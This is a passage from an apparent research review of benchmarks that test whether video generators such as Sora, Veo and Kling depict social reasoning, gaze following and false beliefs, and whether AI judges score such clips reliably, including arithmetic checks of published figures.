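| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

The human scores come from the preliminary photographs, which Zhang and colleagues consider about as hard as the new ones. GPT-5.2's scores come from photographs in which the man held his head however he liked.

In the other photographs, Zhang and colleagues controlled his head and eyes separately. He first turned his head towards an object, such as a kettle, and looked at it. Then he kept his head still and moved only his eyes, first to the tulips and then to the toy rabbit. Only the direction of his gaze differs between these pictures, so a model that gives the same answer to all of them isn't using it.

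When a person's head and eyes pointed at different objects and there were at least three to choose from, GPT-5.2 picked the object the head was facing more often than the one the eyes were looking at. Moving the eyes further from the head's direction had no reliable effect on its answers. A Qwen model behaved the same way. GPT-4o did a little better because its answers shifted somewhat with the eyes, but it still relied mainly on the head.

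Zhang and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Low resolution wasn't the cause, because people saw the photographs at the same resolution and sharper versions didn't help GPT-5.2. Telling the models to find the eyes and trace the line of sight made almost no difference, so confusing instructions probably weren't the cause either. The models made bigger mistakes when the objects were closer together, so their answers did depend on the picture.

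The most likely cause is the training data. People in ordinary photographs usually face what they are looking at, so a model can do well by learning to follow the head. GazeLLE, a model built to detect gaze, had done as well as people on photographs from the internet, but it was right in only 16% of the cases where the man's head and eyes pointed in different directions. After further training on some of Zhang's photographs, it got 34% of such cases right, which is clearly better but still poor.

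A judge with this weakness might pass a clip that people would fail, such as one where a boy's head turns towards the red toy while his eyes stay on the woman. It might also fail a clip where he glances at the toy without moving his head, which people would pass. Wrongly passing clips could partly explain why people were stricter than Gemini about whether clips showed the expected behaviour, though Peng and colleagues don't break their comparison down by task.

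Video offers cues that a photograph lacks. The woman's head may turn and the boy's head follow a moment later, or he may walk over and pick up the toy. Either cue lets the judge infer what he was looking at without a clear view of his eyes. Many gaze-following clips probably include such a head turn, because the prompts describe a woman who turns to look at something. The judge is most likely to be wrong about clips where the only cue is a quick sideways glance.

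The study's main limitation here is that it didn't test the judges used in SVBench or *MindWorldBench*. Zhang and colleagues left Gemini 3 Pro out of the main study because Google restricted how often they could query it. They also photographed only one man and told the models to answer without explaining their reasoning, so another judge working through a clip step by step might do better than GPT-5.2 did.

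### What models understand when they watch people

Tests in which models answer questions about videos are closer to the judge's task. *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 1,000 questions about 630 recorded episodes of people interacting. It scored each model twice, first on its answers alone and then with credit deducted when its explanation had little support in the video.

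Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge in *MindWorldBench*, scored 91% on the stricter measure for recognising visible social cues, such as who is speaking or gesturing to whom. It scored 76% on people's psychological states, 60% on what they needed, and only 45% on timing, meaning whether and when somebody should step in. Timing was the weakest of the eight abilities for all 17 models. On answers alone, the best commercial model got 67% of the timing questions right, compared with 79% for people on a sample of the questions. Even when an answer was correct, the evidence the model gave was weak or contradicted by the video about half the time.

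Given this pattern, the automatic judge should usually detect that the woman has turned to the girl and put an arm around her. It is more likely to be wrong about whether the girl wanted company, or whether the woman should have waited.

These scores also overstate how much the models learn from the videos. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smaller models, scored 64% with only the questions and 77% when it also had the videos. A judge that receives the expected behaviour along with the clip could rely on the text in the same way.

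*MimeQA*, by Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, contains 806 questions about 101 videos of mime artists, who act out a story without speaking and mostly without props. Using mime makes the questions harder to answer without watching the videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which SVBench uses as its judge, answered 38.3% correctly, compared with 86.0% for people.

| What the question is about | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini without the video | People |
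| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The imagined object or activity | 28.4% | 4.4% | 89.8% |
| The order and causes of events | 28.6% | 12.2% | 88.8% |
| Intentions | 31.6% | 10.8% | 87.3% |
| Feelings | 43.7% | 19.5% | 83.9% |
| Theory of mind | 54.7% | 32.0% | 93.3% |

Gemini did better on theory of mind than on the order of events. Part of the reason may be that it could answer nearly a third of the theory-of-mind questions without seeing anything, as the third column shows. Li and colleagues explain that questions about a whole video often include extra context that lets a model infer the answer.

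Mime is harder to follow than most generated clips because a mime's violin is invisible, while the park bench and the ice cream in a clip can be seen. The low score on order and causes is still a concern. If the woman in a clip gets up and walks towards the girl before the girl starts to cry, she can't be responding to the crying, but a judge that loses track of the order could conclude that she is.

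Niu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Room*, looked at longer chains of cause and effect. In one example, a man holds out his hand for a handshake, but the other man doesn't notice and greets someone else. The first man then puts his hand on his own head, as if he had meant to do that all along. A person watching will understand that he is covering his embarrassment, which a description of the visible action alone would leave out.

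R3-Bench uses videos in which experts mapped how events, beliefs, intentions and feelings lead to one another, and it asks about each link. Niu and colleagues found that leading models were far worse than people at reasoning consistently along a chain of these links. One part of the benchmark contains only questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro had answered wrongly, so scores on that part don't measure how often models misread ordinary scenes.

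Two of these tests use their own AI judges and report agreement figures similar to the one in *MindWorldBench*, but these figures are weaker evidence that the judge can be trusted. In *MimeQA*, GPT-4o agreed with a person on 92% of a sample of answers, but it only had to decide whether a written answer matched the correct one, without watching the video. In *PsycheMME*, psychology experts endorsed 90% of the judge's decisions, but they saw each decision before giving their opinion, which makes it easier to agree than if they had scored the answer themselves.

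### Replacing the judge

*VGI-Bench* tested how much the choice of judge matters. Four models used the same procedure to score the clips in more than 1,100 pairs, and people had said which clip in each pair was better. The measure was AUC, which is 1 if a judge's scores perfectly predict which clip people preferred and 0.5 if they predict no better than chance.

| Judge | AUC | Pairs on which it agreed with people |
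| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.803 | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.690 | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.624 | 59.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.478 | 47.9% |

The judge's scores went from fairly informative to useless even though the clips and instructions stayed the same. Changing how the judge viewed the clips mattered less. Gemini's AUC fell to 0.772 when the team stopped giving it extra frames from suspicious moments, and to 0.753 when they stopped dividing the clip into short segments.

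The gap between judges may be smaller in other settings. The tasks were puzzles and physical jobs such as mazes and packing a bag, not social scenes, and the models were relatively cheap. Gemini was also the team's main judge, so if they developed the instructions by testing them on Gemini, the procedure may suit it best. But the team had discarded pairs on which two people gave opposite answers, so even Gemini's 73% is a score on the clearer cases.

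Gemini and a larger Claude model ranked the generators in the same order in Inbasekar's comparison. But ranking generators by their averages is easier than choosing between individual clips, because some mistakes cancel out over hundreds of clips. Those mistakes still matter when a researcher wants to know whether one particular clip shows the woman helping.

Taking the majority verdict of several judges works only if they make different mistakes. Hu and colleagues tried this with eight commercial models on their timing questions. The most common answer was right 58% of the time, compared with 67% for the best single model. On 21 questions, at least five of the eight models chose the same wrong answer. Similarly, if most vision-language models judge gaze by head direction and ignore the eyes, a panel of them will often agree on the wrong object.

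### Whether Gemini favours Veo

Both *SVBench* and *MindWorldBench* use a Google Gemini model to judge a set of generators that includes Google's Veo 3.1. The judge and Veo are separate models, but prompt rewriting could link them. *VGI-Bench* notes that many commercial generators may rewrite a user's prompt before making the clip. If Veo used a Gemini model for this, that model might add a social response to the prompt, such as a woman comforting a girl, and a related model would then judge the clip. The clip would tend to match the judge's idea of the right response, including any mistakes in that idea.

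The scores show no obvious favouritism towards Veo. In SVBench, OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro beat Veo by 79.6% to 72.4%. This rules out a bias large enough to put Veo first, but not a smaller one, since Veo might have scored 65% from a neutral judge. In VGI-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash placed Veo seventh out of nine. Veo came first in MindWorldBench for acting on the character's mental state, but the same judge gave it the joint lowest score for visual quality. A general preference for Veo would probably have raised both scores.

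Inbasekar's comparison is better evidence because a model from another company, Claude, scored the same clips. Claude's scores were lower than Gemini's by about the same amount for Veo as for the other generators, so Gemini apparently didn't favour Veo. But these scores were for general video quality, so they don't rule out bias in how Gemini judges social behaviour.

*PsycheMME* gives more direct evidence on self-preference, because its judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the 17 models tested and graded its own explanations. Qwen's score fell from 80.0% for answers alone to 72.7% when explanations also counted, so it kept 91% of its original score. Seven of the eight commercial models kept a larger share. Any bias towards its own explanations was too small to raise Qwen's share above theirs.

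The best way to settle the question for social scenes would be to compare Gemini's scores with people's for each generator separately. If Gemini passed 10% more of Veo's clips than people did, but no more of Sora's, that would suggest favouritism. Peng and colleagues already have both sets of scores for 160 clips, but with only 20 from each generator, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

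## How video generators perform on thirty social situations

Before anyone tested video generators for social reasoning, Conwell and Ullman's *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (2022) reported a simpler test of whether DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, could draw two things in a given relation. Eight relations were physical, such as "in" and "under". The other seven, such as "pushing", "helping" and "hindering", needed an agent. For each relation, Conwell and Ullman wrote five prompts by randomly pairing people, animals and objects, and DALL-E 2 made 18 images per prompt. Then 169 people picked out the images that matched each prompt.

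On average, people accepted only 22% of the images. DALL-E 2 did better on relations that need an agent (28%) than on physical ones (17%), but this is weak evidence that it is good at social scenes. People accepted 87% of the images for "a child touching a bowl" but only 11% of those for "a monkey touching an iguana". A generator that had learned a general concept of touching should do well on both, so the training pictures probably included many children with bowls. Conwell and Ullman also suspected that people read helping into ambiguous pictures. If two robots are touching and the caption says that one is helping the other, people can easily imagine how that could be true.

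SVBench is open to both objections. Films often show an adult comforting a child, and a judge given the expected behaviour may read it into a clip.

### Scores on the fifteen short tasks

Peng and colleagues ran eight text-to-video generators on the fifteen short tasks. Each score is the share of the judge's answers that were "yes", not the share of clips in which the characters behaved as expected.

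| Generator | Overall | Best task | Worst task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sora 2 Pro | 79.6% | Empathic concern (100%) | Gaze following, instrumental helping (62.2%) |
| Veo 3.1 | 72.4% | Empathic concern (100%) | Personal space (45.0%) |
| Hailuo 02 | 56.4% | Empathic concern, dominant posture (80.0%) | Leading and following (40.0%) |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 52.2% | Empathic concern (76.0%) | Gaze following (33.3%) |
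| Wan 2.2 | 48.3% | Catching another's emotion (88.9%) | Queueing (20.0%) |
| LongCat-Video | 39.2% | Catching another's emotion (65.0%) | Queueing (20.0%) |
| HunyuanVideo | 30.8% | Attending to an object together (50.0%) | Choosing a tool (17.5%) |
| LTX-1.0 | 27.6% | Catching another's emotion (57.8%) | Costly helping (15.0%) |

The top four generators are commercial and the rest are open-source. The commercial generators had an advantage because their clips lasted eight seconds instead of five, which gave characters more time to notice something and respond. The two groups' scores aren't sharply divided, since the open-source Wan 2.2 came within four points of the commercial Kling.

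A generator's scores vary as much across tasks as scores vary between generators. Veo's scores on its best and worst tasks are 55 points apart, more than the gap between its overall score and LTX-1.0's. The last column below shows each task's average score across all eight generators.

| Task | Sora 2 Pro | Veo 3.1 | All eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catching another's emotion | 82.2% | 88.9% | 71.5% |
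| Empathic concern | 100% | 100% | 65.8% |
| Understanding pointing | 87.5% | 82.5% | 61.7% |
| Taking turns | 94.3% | 85.7% | 60.6% |
| Dominant posture | 75.0% | 82.5% | 59.9% |
| Attending to an object together | 82.5% | 82.5% | 51.4% |
| Choosing a tool | 85.0% | 85.0% | 50.5% |
| Costly helping | 95.0% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| Instrumental helping | 62.2% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| Reaching around an obstacle | 68.6% | 62.9% | 43.9% |
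| Queueing | 82.5% | 75.6% | 43.4% |
| Gaze following | 62.2% | 68.9% | 43.3% |
| Leading and following | 77.8% | 64.4% | 43.3% |
| Helping based on what the other person sees | 84.4% | 53.3% | 42.2% |
| Personal space | 65.0% | 45.0% | 39.0% |

The easiest task overall is catching another's emotion. It takes little inference, because a generator can pass by giving two characters the same expression. The hardest task, personal space, has the least definite right answer.

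Six of the eight generators did better with pointing than with gaze. Peng and colleagues say that Hailuo and Kling seem to depend on explicit signals like a pointing arm. But some of the difference may come from the judge, because an outstretched arm is easier to see than the direction of someone's eyes.

Sora and Veo both got full marks for empathic concern but did far worse on instrumental helping. The prompts probably explain part of this, since the easy prompt for the ice cream scene already describes the woman kneeling with open arms. Instrumental helping also takes more animation, because one character has to try for an object and fail before another gets it. Sora's 95% on costly helping would be odd in a person, who would have to give something up to help, but Sora only has to depict the help.

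### How many clips are behind each score

Judging from the percentages, each short task appears to have had between five and nine clips per generator. Every clip gets five answers, so a task with eight clips has 40 answers and its score must be a multiple of 2.5%. Veo's 45% on personal space fits 18 yeses out of 40. The commercial generators' scores on empathic concern are all multiples of 4%, which fits five clips.

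This is an inference, but it is consistent with the published scores. Veo's fifteen tasks total 438 yeses from 121 clips, and 438 / 605 is 72.4%, Veo's published overall score. The same calculation reproduces the published scores of Hailuo and Kling and comes within 0.1 points of Sora's.

A perfect score on five clips is weak evidence that a generator is reliable. A generator that showed the woman comforting the girl only 55% of the time would still do so in all five clips about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

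Middling scores are even harder to interpret, because a clip can earn four yeses without showing the expected behaviour. Veo could have earned its 18 yeses on personal space whether characters kept the right distance in all eight clips or in none. Even Sora's task scores guarantee the expected behaviour in only 26 of about 120 clips. The real number is surely much higher, but it can't be calculated from the scores.

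The overall scores are steadier. Sora leads Veo by seven points, with a margin of error of about 5 points if a clip's five answers are independent and about 11 points if they always agree. The true margin is somewhere in between, so Sora's lead may be due to chance. Veo's 16-point lead over Hailuo is larger than the margin under either assumption. The order of Hailuo, Kling and Wan 2.2 is uncertain.

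### Why some generators did better on hard prompts

Peng and colleagues report results by difficulty for the four commercial generators. Only two of them scored lower on hard prompts than on easy ones, even though hard prompts contain fewer cues.

| Generator | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sora 2 Pro | 73.8% | 84.8% | 79.4% |
| Veo 3.1 | 66.6% | 74.4% | 75.8% |
| Hailuo 02 | 62.6% | 56.8% | 49.8% |
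| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 58.0% | 54.0% | 44.6% |

Their explanation is that Sora and Veo reason about people well enough not to need the extra cues. That would explain steady scores but not rising ones. They add that a short clip may not have room for every cue in an easy prompt, in which case the judge marks it down for faithfulness or missing cues.

That addition could explain the rise, regardless of what Sora and Veo can infer. In the easy version of gaze following, the woman looks at the toy and points to it. If she never points in the clip but the boy looks at the toy anyway, the clip is likely to lose a mark it would have kept under the hard prompt. Sora's gain of 11 points from easy to medium is roughly one more yes in every two clips, and the faithfulness question alone could account for that.

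But extra detail should also hurt Hailuo and Kling, and they did best on the easy prompts. A plausible reason is that some easy prompts also reveal more of the answer. This helps a weaker generator produce a response it might otherwise have missed, which more than makes up for the additional drawing. Sora and Veo would probably have produced the response anyway, so the detail only gives them more to draw.

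Reporting the five answers separately for each level of difficulty would help settle this. If detail is the problem, Sora and Veo should do about equally well on the core question at every level and lose their marks on faithfulness and cues. If they also do worse on the core question when the prompt is easy, there is another cause. A generator that rewrites its prompts may complicate the comparison by adding back the cues that the critic left out of a hard prompt.

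Chance could explain any one of these four trends, because there were only about forty clips per generator at each difficulty level. The contrast between the two pairs is more convincing. From easy to hard, Hailuo and Kling lost 13 points on average, while Sora and Veo gained 7.

### The fifteen long tasks

Peng and colleagues gave the long tasks to three generators built for longer videos, which made 30-second clips. LongLive scored 22.7% overall, SkyReels-V2 20.4% and Self-Forcing 17.8%. (The averages of their published task scores are slightly higher, at 23.1%, 21.8% and 18.7%, but the order is the same.)

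Each task score is based on only three clips, so one yes changes it by 6.7 points. SkyReels-V2 got 12 of its 49 yeses on one task, about whether someone else can see something. Without that task, its average would fall to 17.6%.

The lowest scores provide very little evidence about social reasoning. In 17 of the 45 combinations of generator and task, the judge gave only one yes in fifteen answers, so at least two of the three clips must have failed even the question about whether the picture was stable. All three generators scored this low on completing another person's failed action, a task that most eighteen-month-olds in Meltzoff's experiment completed. The generators can't have failed for the reasons a child might, because most of their clips weren't coherent enough to show an attempt.

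The same problem affects the one failure that Peng and colleagues describe in detail, a clip that LongLive made from the Sally-Anne prompt about the toy mouse. In the clip, the woman never leaves the room. The mouse is still in the shoe box after the girl moves it, and the woman doesn't search for it.

The clip clearly shows a failure to follow instructions. Peng and colleagues also see a failure of social reasoning, but that is not clear. The woman was in the room the whole time and the mouse is where she left it, so nothing in the clip gives her the false belief that a Sally-Anne test requires.

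### Sora, Veo and false beliefs

In tests by Peng and colleagues, Sora and Veo each scored 82.5% on attending to an object together, which tests joint attention, and 100% on empathic concern. These results don't support the broad claim in the team's abstract for CVPR, a computer vision conference, that modern models "systematically fail" at skills including belief reasoning, joint attention and prosocial inference.

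Peng and colleagues didn't run Sora or Veo on the long tasks, which include all the false-belief tasks, so there is no evidence about how well either generator handles beliefs. On the closest short task, helping based on what the other person sees, Sora scored 84.4% and Veo 53.3%. But a generator could do well on that task and still fail a false-belief task by sending Sally to the wrong container.

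The drop from 79.6% on the short tasks to 22.7% on the long ones is also inconclusive. It compares the best generator on one set with the best of three different generators on the other, so it could reflect harder tasks, weaker generators, or both. *MindWorldBench* is a better source of evidence because it tests beliefs directly and includes Veo 3.1.

### Everyday scenes in WorldReasonBench

WorldReasonBench starts from a picture, and many of its prompts about people are explicit requests for a prediction, such as what will happen if someone cuts in line. Unlike SVBench's prompts, these make clear that the clip should show more than they describe.

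Wu and colleagues' "human-centric" category covers more than social reasoning. Of its 78 cases, 15 are social scenes and 10 are about conduct in public. The others include a man hammering nails and a barista making coffee. The comparison of commercial and open-source generators used only nine of the 78 cases.

| Generator | Score on questions about the clip (out of 100) | Rating by people (out of 5) |
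| --- | --- | --- |
| Sora 2 | 44.7 ± 15.3 | 3.10 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 35.9 ± 19.9 | 4.40 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 35.1 ± 17.4 | 3.90 |
| Wan 2.6 | 34.5 ± 20.1 | 3.86 |
| Kling | 32.5 ± 21.0 | 3.99 |

Sora 2 scored highest on the questions, but the other four scores lie within its margin of error. Wu and colleagues advise caution about the ranking in this category.

The results for open-source generators show that scores from only nine cases can be misleading. Wan 2.2 scored 14.5 on the nine cases, fifth of the six open-source generators, but came first on 77 cases with 26.4. HunyuanVideo 1.5 scored 8.1 on the nine cases and 17.2 on the 77.

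The raters, who didn't know which generator had made each clip, ranked Sora last of the five. This was partly because the rating also covers visual appeal and consistency over time, and Sora was weak on both. But they also gave it the lowest marks for reasoning, 3.35 compared with 4.37 for Seedance. Across all of WorldReasonBench's categories, the question-based ranking agreed closely with the human one (a rank correlation of 0.955, where 1 is perfect). The disagreement about human-centric scenes may therefore be another effect of the small sample, especially as Sora received only 34 ratings in this category and each of the others received between 67 and 135.

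Sora 2's 44.7 here can't be compared directly with Sora 2 Pro's 79.6% in SVBench, because the model versions, scenes and questions all differ. Across all of WorldReasonBench, the commercial generators scored 32 to 40, clearly ahead of the open-source ones, which scored 14 to 18.

Wu and colleagues also tried prompts that describe what should happen. Across all categories, including mathematics and physics, this raised Sora 2's accuracy from 35.1% to 45.4%. Sora 2 still got more than half of the questions wrong even with these prompts, so much of its difficulty must lie in showing events rather than predicting them. Nobody has published the same comparison for the social scenes alone, where the events may be easier to show.

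### Newer generators

These scores are for generators that are no longer the latest. According to gen-ai.news' *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio, multilingual lip sync* (2026), Kling 4.0 is competitive with Wan 3.0 and Seedance 2.5. SVBench, WorldReasonBench and *MindWorldBench* tested only earlier versions. Sora had the best SVBench score, but OpenAI has shut it down as a commercial product, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason*.

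Kling 4.0 can make clips of up to 30 seconds, the length Peng and colleagues used for the long tasks, so researchers could now try the Sally-Anne scene on a leading commercial generator. It might still lose track of the box, the bag or the mouse before the woman comes back for the mouse. *OPIS* (2026), a test of whether video models remember objects, includes a clip by Wan 3.0 in which a cat, a coffee table and the sofa area from the starting picture are missing after about ten seconds.

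## Testing whether a stated belief or desire changes what a video character does

*MindWorldBench* tests whether video generators can show characters acting on false beliefs, which the short tasks in SVBench leave out. An image-to-video generator receives a picture that fixes the scene and a zero-action prompt, which states what the character perceives, believes or wants but not what the character does.

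In one example prompt, a person looks at two closed boxes on a table. A small white ball is in the left box, and the right box is empty. The person wants the ball but believes it is in the right box. A correct clip shows the person opening the right box and finding nothing.

### From a belief to an action

The benchmark builds on the belief-desire-intention model, which goes back to a 1987 book by the philosopher Michael Bratman. In this model, beliefs and desires together produce an intention, and the intention produces an action. Bennett pointed out that an action is evidence of a belief only if we know the desire, and vice versa, but here the prompt can state both the belief and the desire.

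*MindWorldBench* adds perception to the model, because what people notice affects what they believe, and expresses the chain as a product of probabilities:

p(V | W, M) = p(V | W, A) × p(A | I) × p(I | M).

W is the world in the starting picture, M is the stated mental state, I is the intention, A is the action and V is the video. The chain runs from right to left:

- p(I | M) is the probability of an intention given the mental state. Someone who wants the ball and thinks it is in the right box will very likely intend to get it from there.
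- p(A | I) is the probability of an action given the intention, here opening the right box.
- p(V | W, A) is the probability of a video given the world and the action. Since the ball is really in the left box, the video should show an empty right box.

(This is the formula for a single intention and action. If several could lead to the same video, the total is the sum of their products.)

The person's intention depends on where they think the ball is, not on where it is, so W doesn't appear in p(I | M). The real location matters only at the end, when the box turns out to be empty. A generator has to base the person's action on their belief, then show a result that fits the ball's real location.

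### Why a generator should pass both halves of a pair

Each picture comes with a counterfactual pair of prompts that differ only in the character's mental state. In the other prompt for the boxes, the person believes the ball is in the *left* box, where it really is.

| How the generator chooses the box | Person believes left (true) | Person believes right (false) | Halves passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
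| From the person's belief | Left | Right | Both |
| From where the ball is | Left | Left | One |
| Always the left box | Left | Left | One |
| At random | Either | Either | Both in 25% of pairs |

A generator that ignores the belief can easily get one of the two prompts right. The prompts differ only in the stated belief, so to get both right, the generator has to show different actions in the same scene. Kosinski's controls for the popcorn story work the same way.

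A generator could pass both halves of the test without connecting beliefs with actions. Each prompt ends with the belief, so a generator would also pass both if it always had the person open the last box mentioned. An experimenter could rule this out by moving the sentence about the ball's real location to the end. That sentence mentions the empty right-hand box last, so a generator following this rule would have the person open the right-hand box both times and pass only one half.

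### The prompts

Five experts designed the cases, and two experts reviewed each design. From more than 2,000 candidates they kept 744 prompts for 372 pictures. The prompts fall into three groups:

- *Belief* prompts vary what the character takes to be true about objects, places or times.
- *Desire* prompts vary preferences, practical needs or social motives.
- *Perception* prompts vary what the character notices. For example, a woman who has seen a wet-floor sign should walk around the puddle, while one who hasn't may step in it.

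The belief prompts differ a lot in how much they leave the generator to infer.

| What the person wants | What the person believes | Natural action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To throw something away | The bin opens with a foot pedal | Step on the pedal |
| To get the ball | The ball is in the right box | Open the right box |
| To give one sweet to each of five people | The left box has six sweets and the right box has four | Take the left box |
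| To turn on the left lamp | The left button controls the right lamp | Press the right button |

The bin prompt nearly names the action, so it leaks the answer even though the action appears only as part of a belief. One prompt about an air conditioner breaks the zero-action rule outright because it describes the person picking up the remote. The generator has to compare numbers for the sweets and override the usual layout of buttons for the lamps.

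In some pairs, doing nothing is a reasonable response to one of the prompts. For example, a person who wants to cross a river safely and believes the bridge could collapse should stay on the bank. A generator whose characters rarely move might pass that prompt by accident. Pairs in which the character must choose between two visible actions, such as opening one box or the other, avoid this problem.

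Many of the belief prompts also involve only one person and an object. They test whether mental states lead to behaviour, which social reasoning requires, but not whether one character responds to another's mental state, as the woman on the park bench has to.

### Five measures and eleven generators

The generators made clips of five to eight seconds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them on five measures.

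| Measure | What the judge decides |
| --- | --- |
| Visual quality | How good the clip looks, from 1 to 5 |
| Commonsense plausibility | How well it fits basic physics and everyday knowledge, from 1 to 5 |
| Action occurrence | Which of two candidate actions it shows, if either |
| Intention accuracy | Whether the action fits the stated mental state |
| World-state maintenance | Whether the scene after the action still fits the facts |

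If the person opened the right box and took out a ball, the clip would pass on intention accuracy and fail on world-state maintenance.

| Generator | Visual quality | Commonsense plausibility | Intention accuracy | World-state maintenance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veo 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 59.5% | 61.4% |
| Kling V3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 47.2% | 66.3% |
| Wan 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 39.0% | 59.9% |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 4.3 | 4.3 | 29.3% | 52.9% |
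| Wan 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 28.7% | 54.0% |
| CogVideoX | 3.9 | 4.0 | 27.7% | 54.2% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 23.0% | 68.3% |
| LongCat-Video | 4.4 | 4.6 | 22.2% | 65.1% |
| Runway Gen-4 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 18.6% | 49.4% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 13.0% | 32.5% |
| LTX 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 11.9% | 58.7% |

The three generators with the highest visual quality all scored below 29% on intention accuracy, so visual quality is not a reliable guide to correct behaviour. With 744 prompts, the margin of error on Veo's score is about 3.5 points, so its 12-point lead over Kling is unlikely to be due to chance.

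Ten of the eleven generators scored below 50%. The two halves of each pair call for different actions, so a generator that ignored the mental state and always showed one of the two actions would get about half its clips right. Scores far below 50% therefore suggest that many clips showed neither action.

If LTX was right at least half the time when it showed one of the two actions, those actions appeared in at most 2 × 11.9% = 23.8% of its clips, and at least three-quarters of its clips showed neither. The same rough calculation suggests that five generators showed neither action in more than half of their clips. *MindWorldBench* acknowledges that such clips can't show whether the generator linked the mental state to the right behaviour.

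Inactivity could also explain why HunyuanVideo did so well on world-state maintenance but so badly on intention accuracy. If the person never touches either box, nothing in the scene can contradict the facts.

### Omniscient bias

Some characters act on the true state of the world instead of on what they believe. *MindWorldBench* calls this "omniscient bias." A generator with this bias would send the person to the left box in both conditions. Three-year-olds make the same mistake when they say Sally will look where the marble really is.

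The benchmark's text describes this as a frequent failure but gives no separate rate for it. The rate can't be worked out from intention accuracy, because clips in which the character does nothing or something irrelevant also lower it. Omniscient bias can make a generator fail at most one clip in each pair, so it can't by itself explain scores as low as LTX's.

Veo's results by prompt type don't show a special problem with beliefs either. It scored 58.3% on belief, 58.6% on perception and 61.6% on desire. But this is weak evidence against the bias, because many belief prompts don't involve a false belief. In one pair, the person believes the left armchair is the clean one in one prompt and the right armchair in the other. Neither prompt specifies which is really clean, so there is no true state for the character to act on.

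Counting wrong choices in the false-belief prompts wouldn't be enough to measure the bias. A generator that opened boxes at random would pick the ball's real location half the time. A better measure would compare true-belief and false-belief prompts, using only clips that show one of the two actions:

| | Correct when the belief is true | Correct when the belief is false | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
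| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Has a strong omniscient bias | 90% | 30% | 60 points |

These figures are invented. The ball would also have to be in the right-hand box in half the pairs, so that a habit of opening the left-hand box wouldn't be mistaken for knowledge of where the ball is.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) measures a similar mistake in language models, using 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, Mary picks up a can with mouldy crisps inside and walks to the cashier. One question is whether Mary is aware of the mould. Another is whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould. The wrong answer to this kind of question is always what someone who knew about the problem would do.

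Claude 3 Haiku correctly identified what characters knew 87.2% of the time, but correctly predicted what they would do only 23.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so it consistently predicted that uninformed characters would act as if they were informed. GPT-5, the newest model in the comparison, scored 98.5% on knowledge and 64.4% on actions. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance because of the snake, even though the neighbour couldn't see it.

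Video generators also fail on prompt pairs that don't involve beliefs or desires. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses 319 frames from real footage of driving and robot arms, each with two prompts that differ in one physical detail, such as whether a car brakes gently or hard. None of the nine generators scored above 52% when the two clips had to differ in the right way, and the open-source ones scored around 28%. In many pairs, each clip was convincing on its own, but the two didn't differ as they should.

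When a person opens the same box in both conditions, the generator may simply be insensitive to small changes in a prompt. Cai and colleagues also found that scores were higher for changes with obvious visual effects. Changes in force or speed scored 40.4%, compared with 14.2% for changes in how slippery a surface was. The mental-state pairs could show a similar difference, because it is easier to see whether someone opens the left or right box than whether someone pushes or pulls a door.

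### Figures that don't add up

*MindWorldBench* reports that Veo passed both halves of 54.2% of pairs, Wan 2.6 of 51.1% and Kling of 50.0%. These percentages must come from a subset of the 372 pairs. Passing both halves of 51.1% of all pairs would have given Wan an intention accuracy of at least 51.1%, but its accuracy was 39.0%. Kling's accuracy, 47.2%, was also lower than its pair score.

The subset is probably small. LTX passed both halves of 8.3% of pairs and neither half of 47.9%, which is consistent with 4 and 23 pairs out of 48. Veo's and Kling's results match 26 and 24 out of 48, and Wan's matches 24 out of 47. If these counts are right, Veo was only two pairs ahead of Kling, and each result has a margin of error of about 14 points.

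The subset also can't be a typical sample. LTX was right on about 30% of its prompts (the 8.3% of pairs with both prompts right, plus half of the 43.8% with only one right), compared with 11.9% overall. Perhaps the researchers chose pairs in which the generators tended to show a recognisable action. Veo's 54.2% pass rate on the subset therefore isn't an estimate of its pass rate on all 372 pairs, which its overall accuracy only places between 19% and 59.5%.

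A separate analysis sorts clips by whether the action, the state of the scene, both or neither was correct. Clips with both correct count towards intention accuracy and world-state maintenance alike, so they cancel out when one is subtracted from the other:

intention accuracy − world-state maintenance = action correct only − state correct only.

| Generator | Left-hand side, in points | Right-hand side, in points |
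| --- | --- | --- |
| Wan 2.6 | 39.0 − 59.9 = −20.9 | 15.2 − 35.9 = −20.7 |
| Veo 3.1 | 59.5 − 61.4 = −1.9 | 8.9 − 45.6 = −36.7 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 23.0 − 68.3 = −45.3 | 18.5 − 42.4 = −23.9 |

The two sides agree for Wan 2.6, allowing for rounding, but not for Veo or HunyuanVideo. Wan 2.2's figures are inconsistent in another way, because the action and state were both correct in 34.8% of its clips, but the action was correct in only 28.7%.

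A subset could again be the reason, since the five shares reported for Wan 2.6, Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo all equal whole numbers of clips out of 92. If so, Wan 2.6's agreement is a coincidence. But these can't be the same clips as in the pair analysis. Veo wasn't among the top three for getting both action and state right, so it did so in at most 29.4% of clips, the share for third-placed Seedance. It got only the action right in another 8.9%, so its actions were correct in at most 38.3% of clips, compared with at least 54.2% in the pairs.

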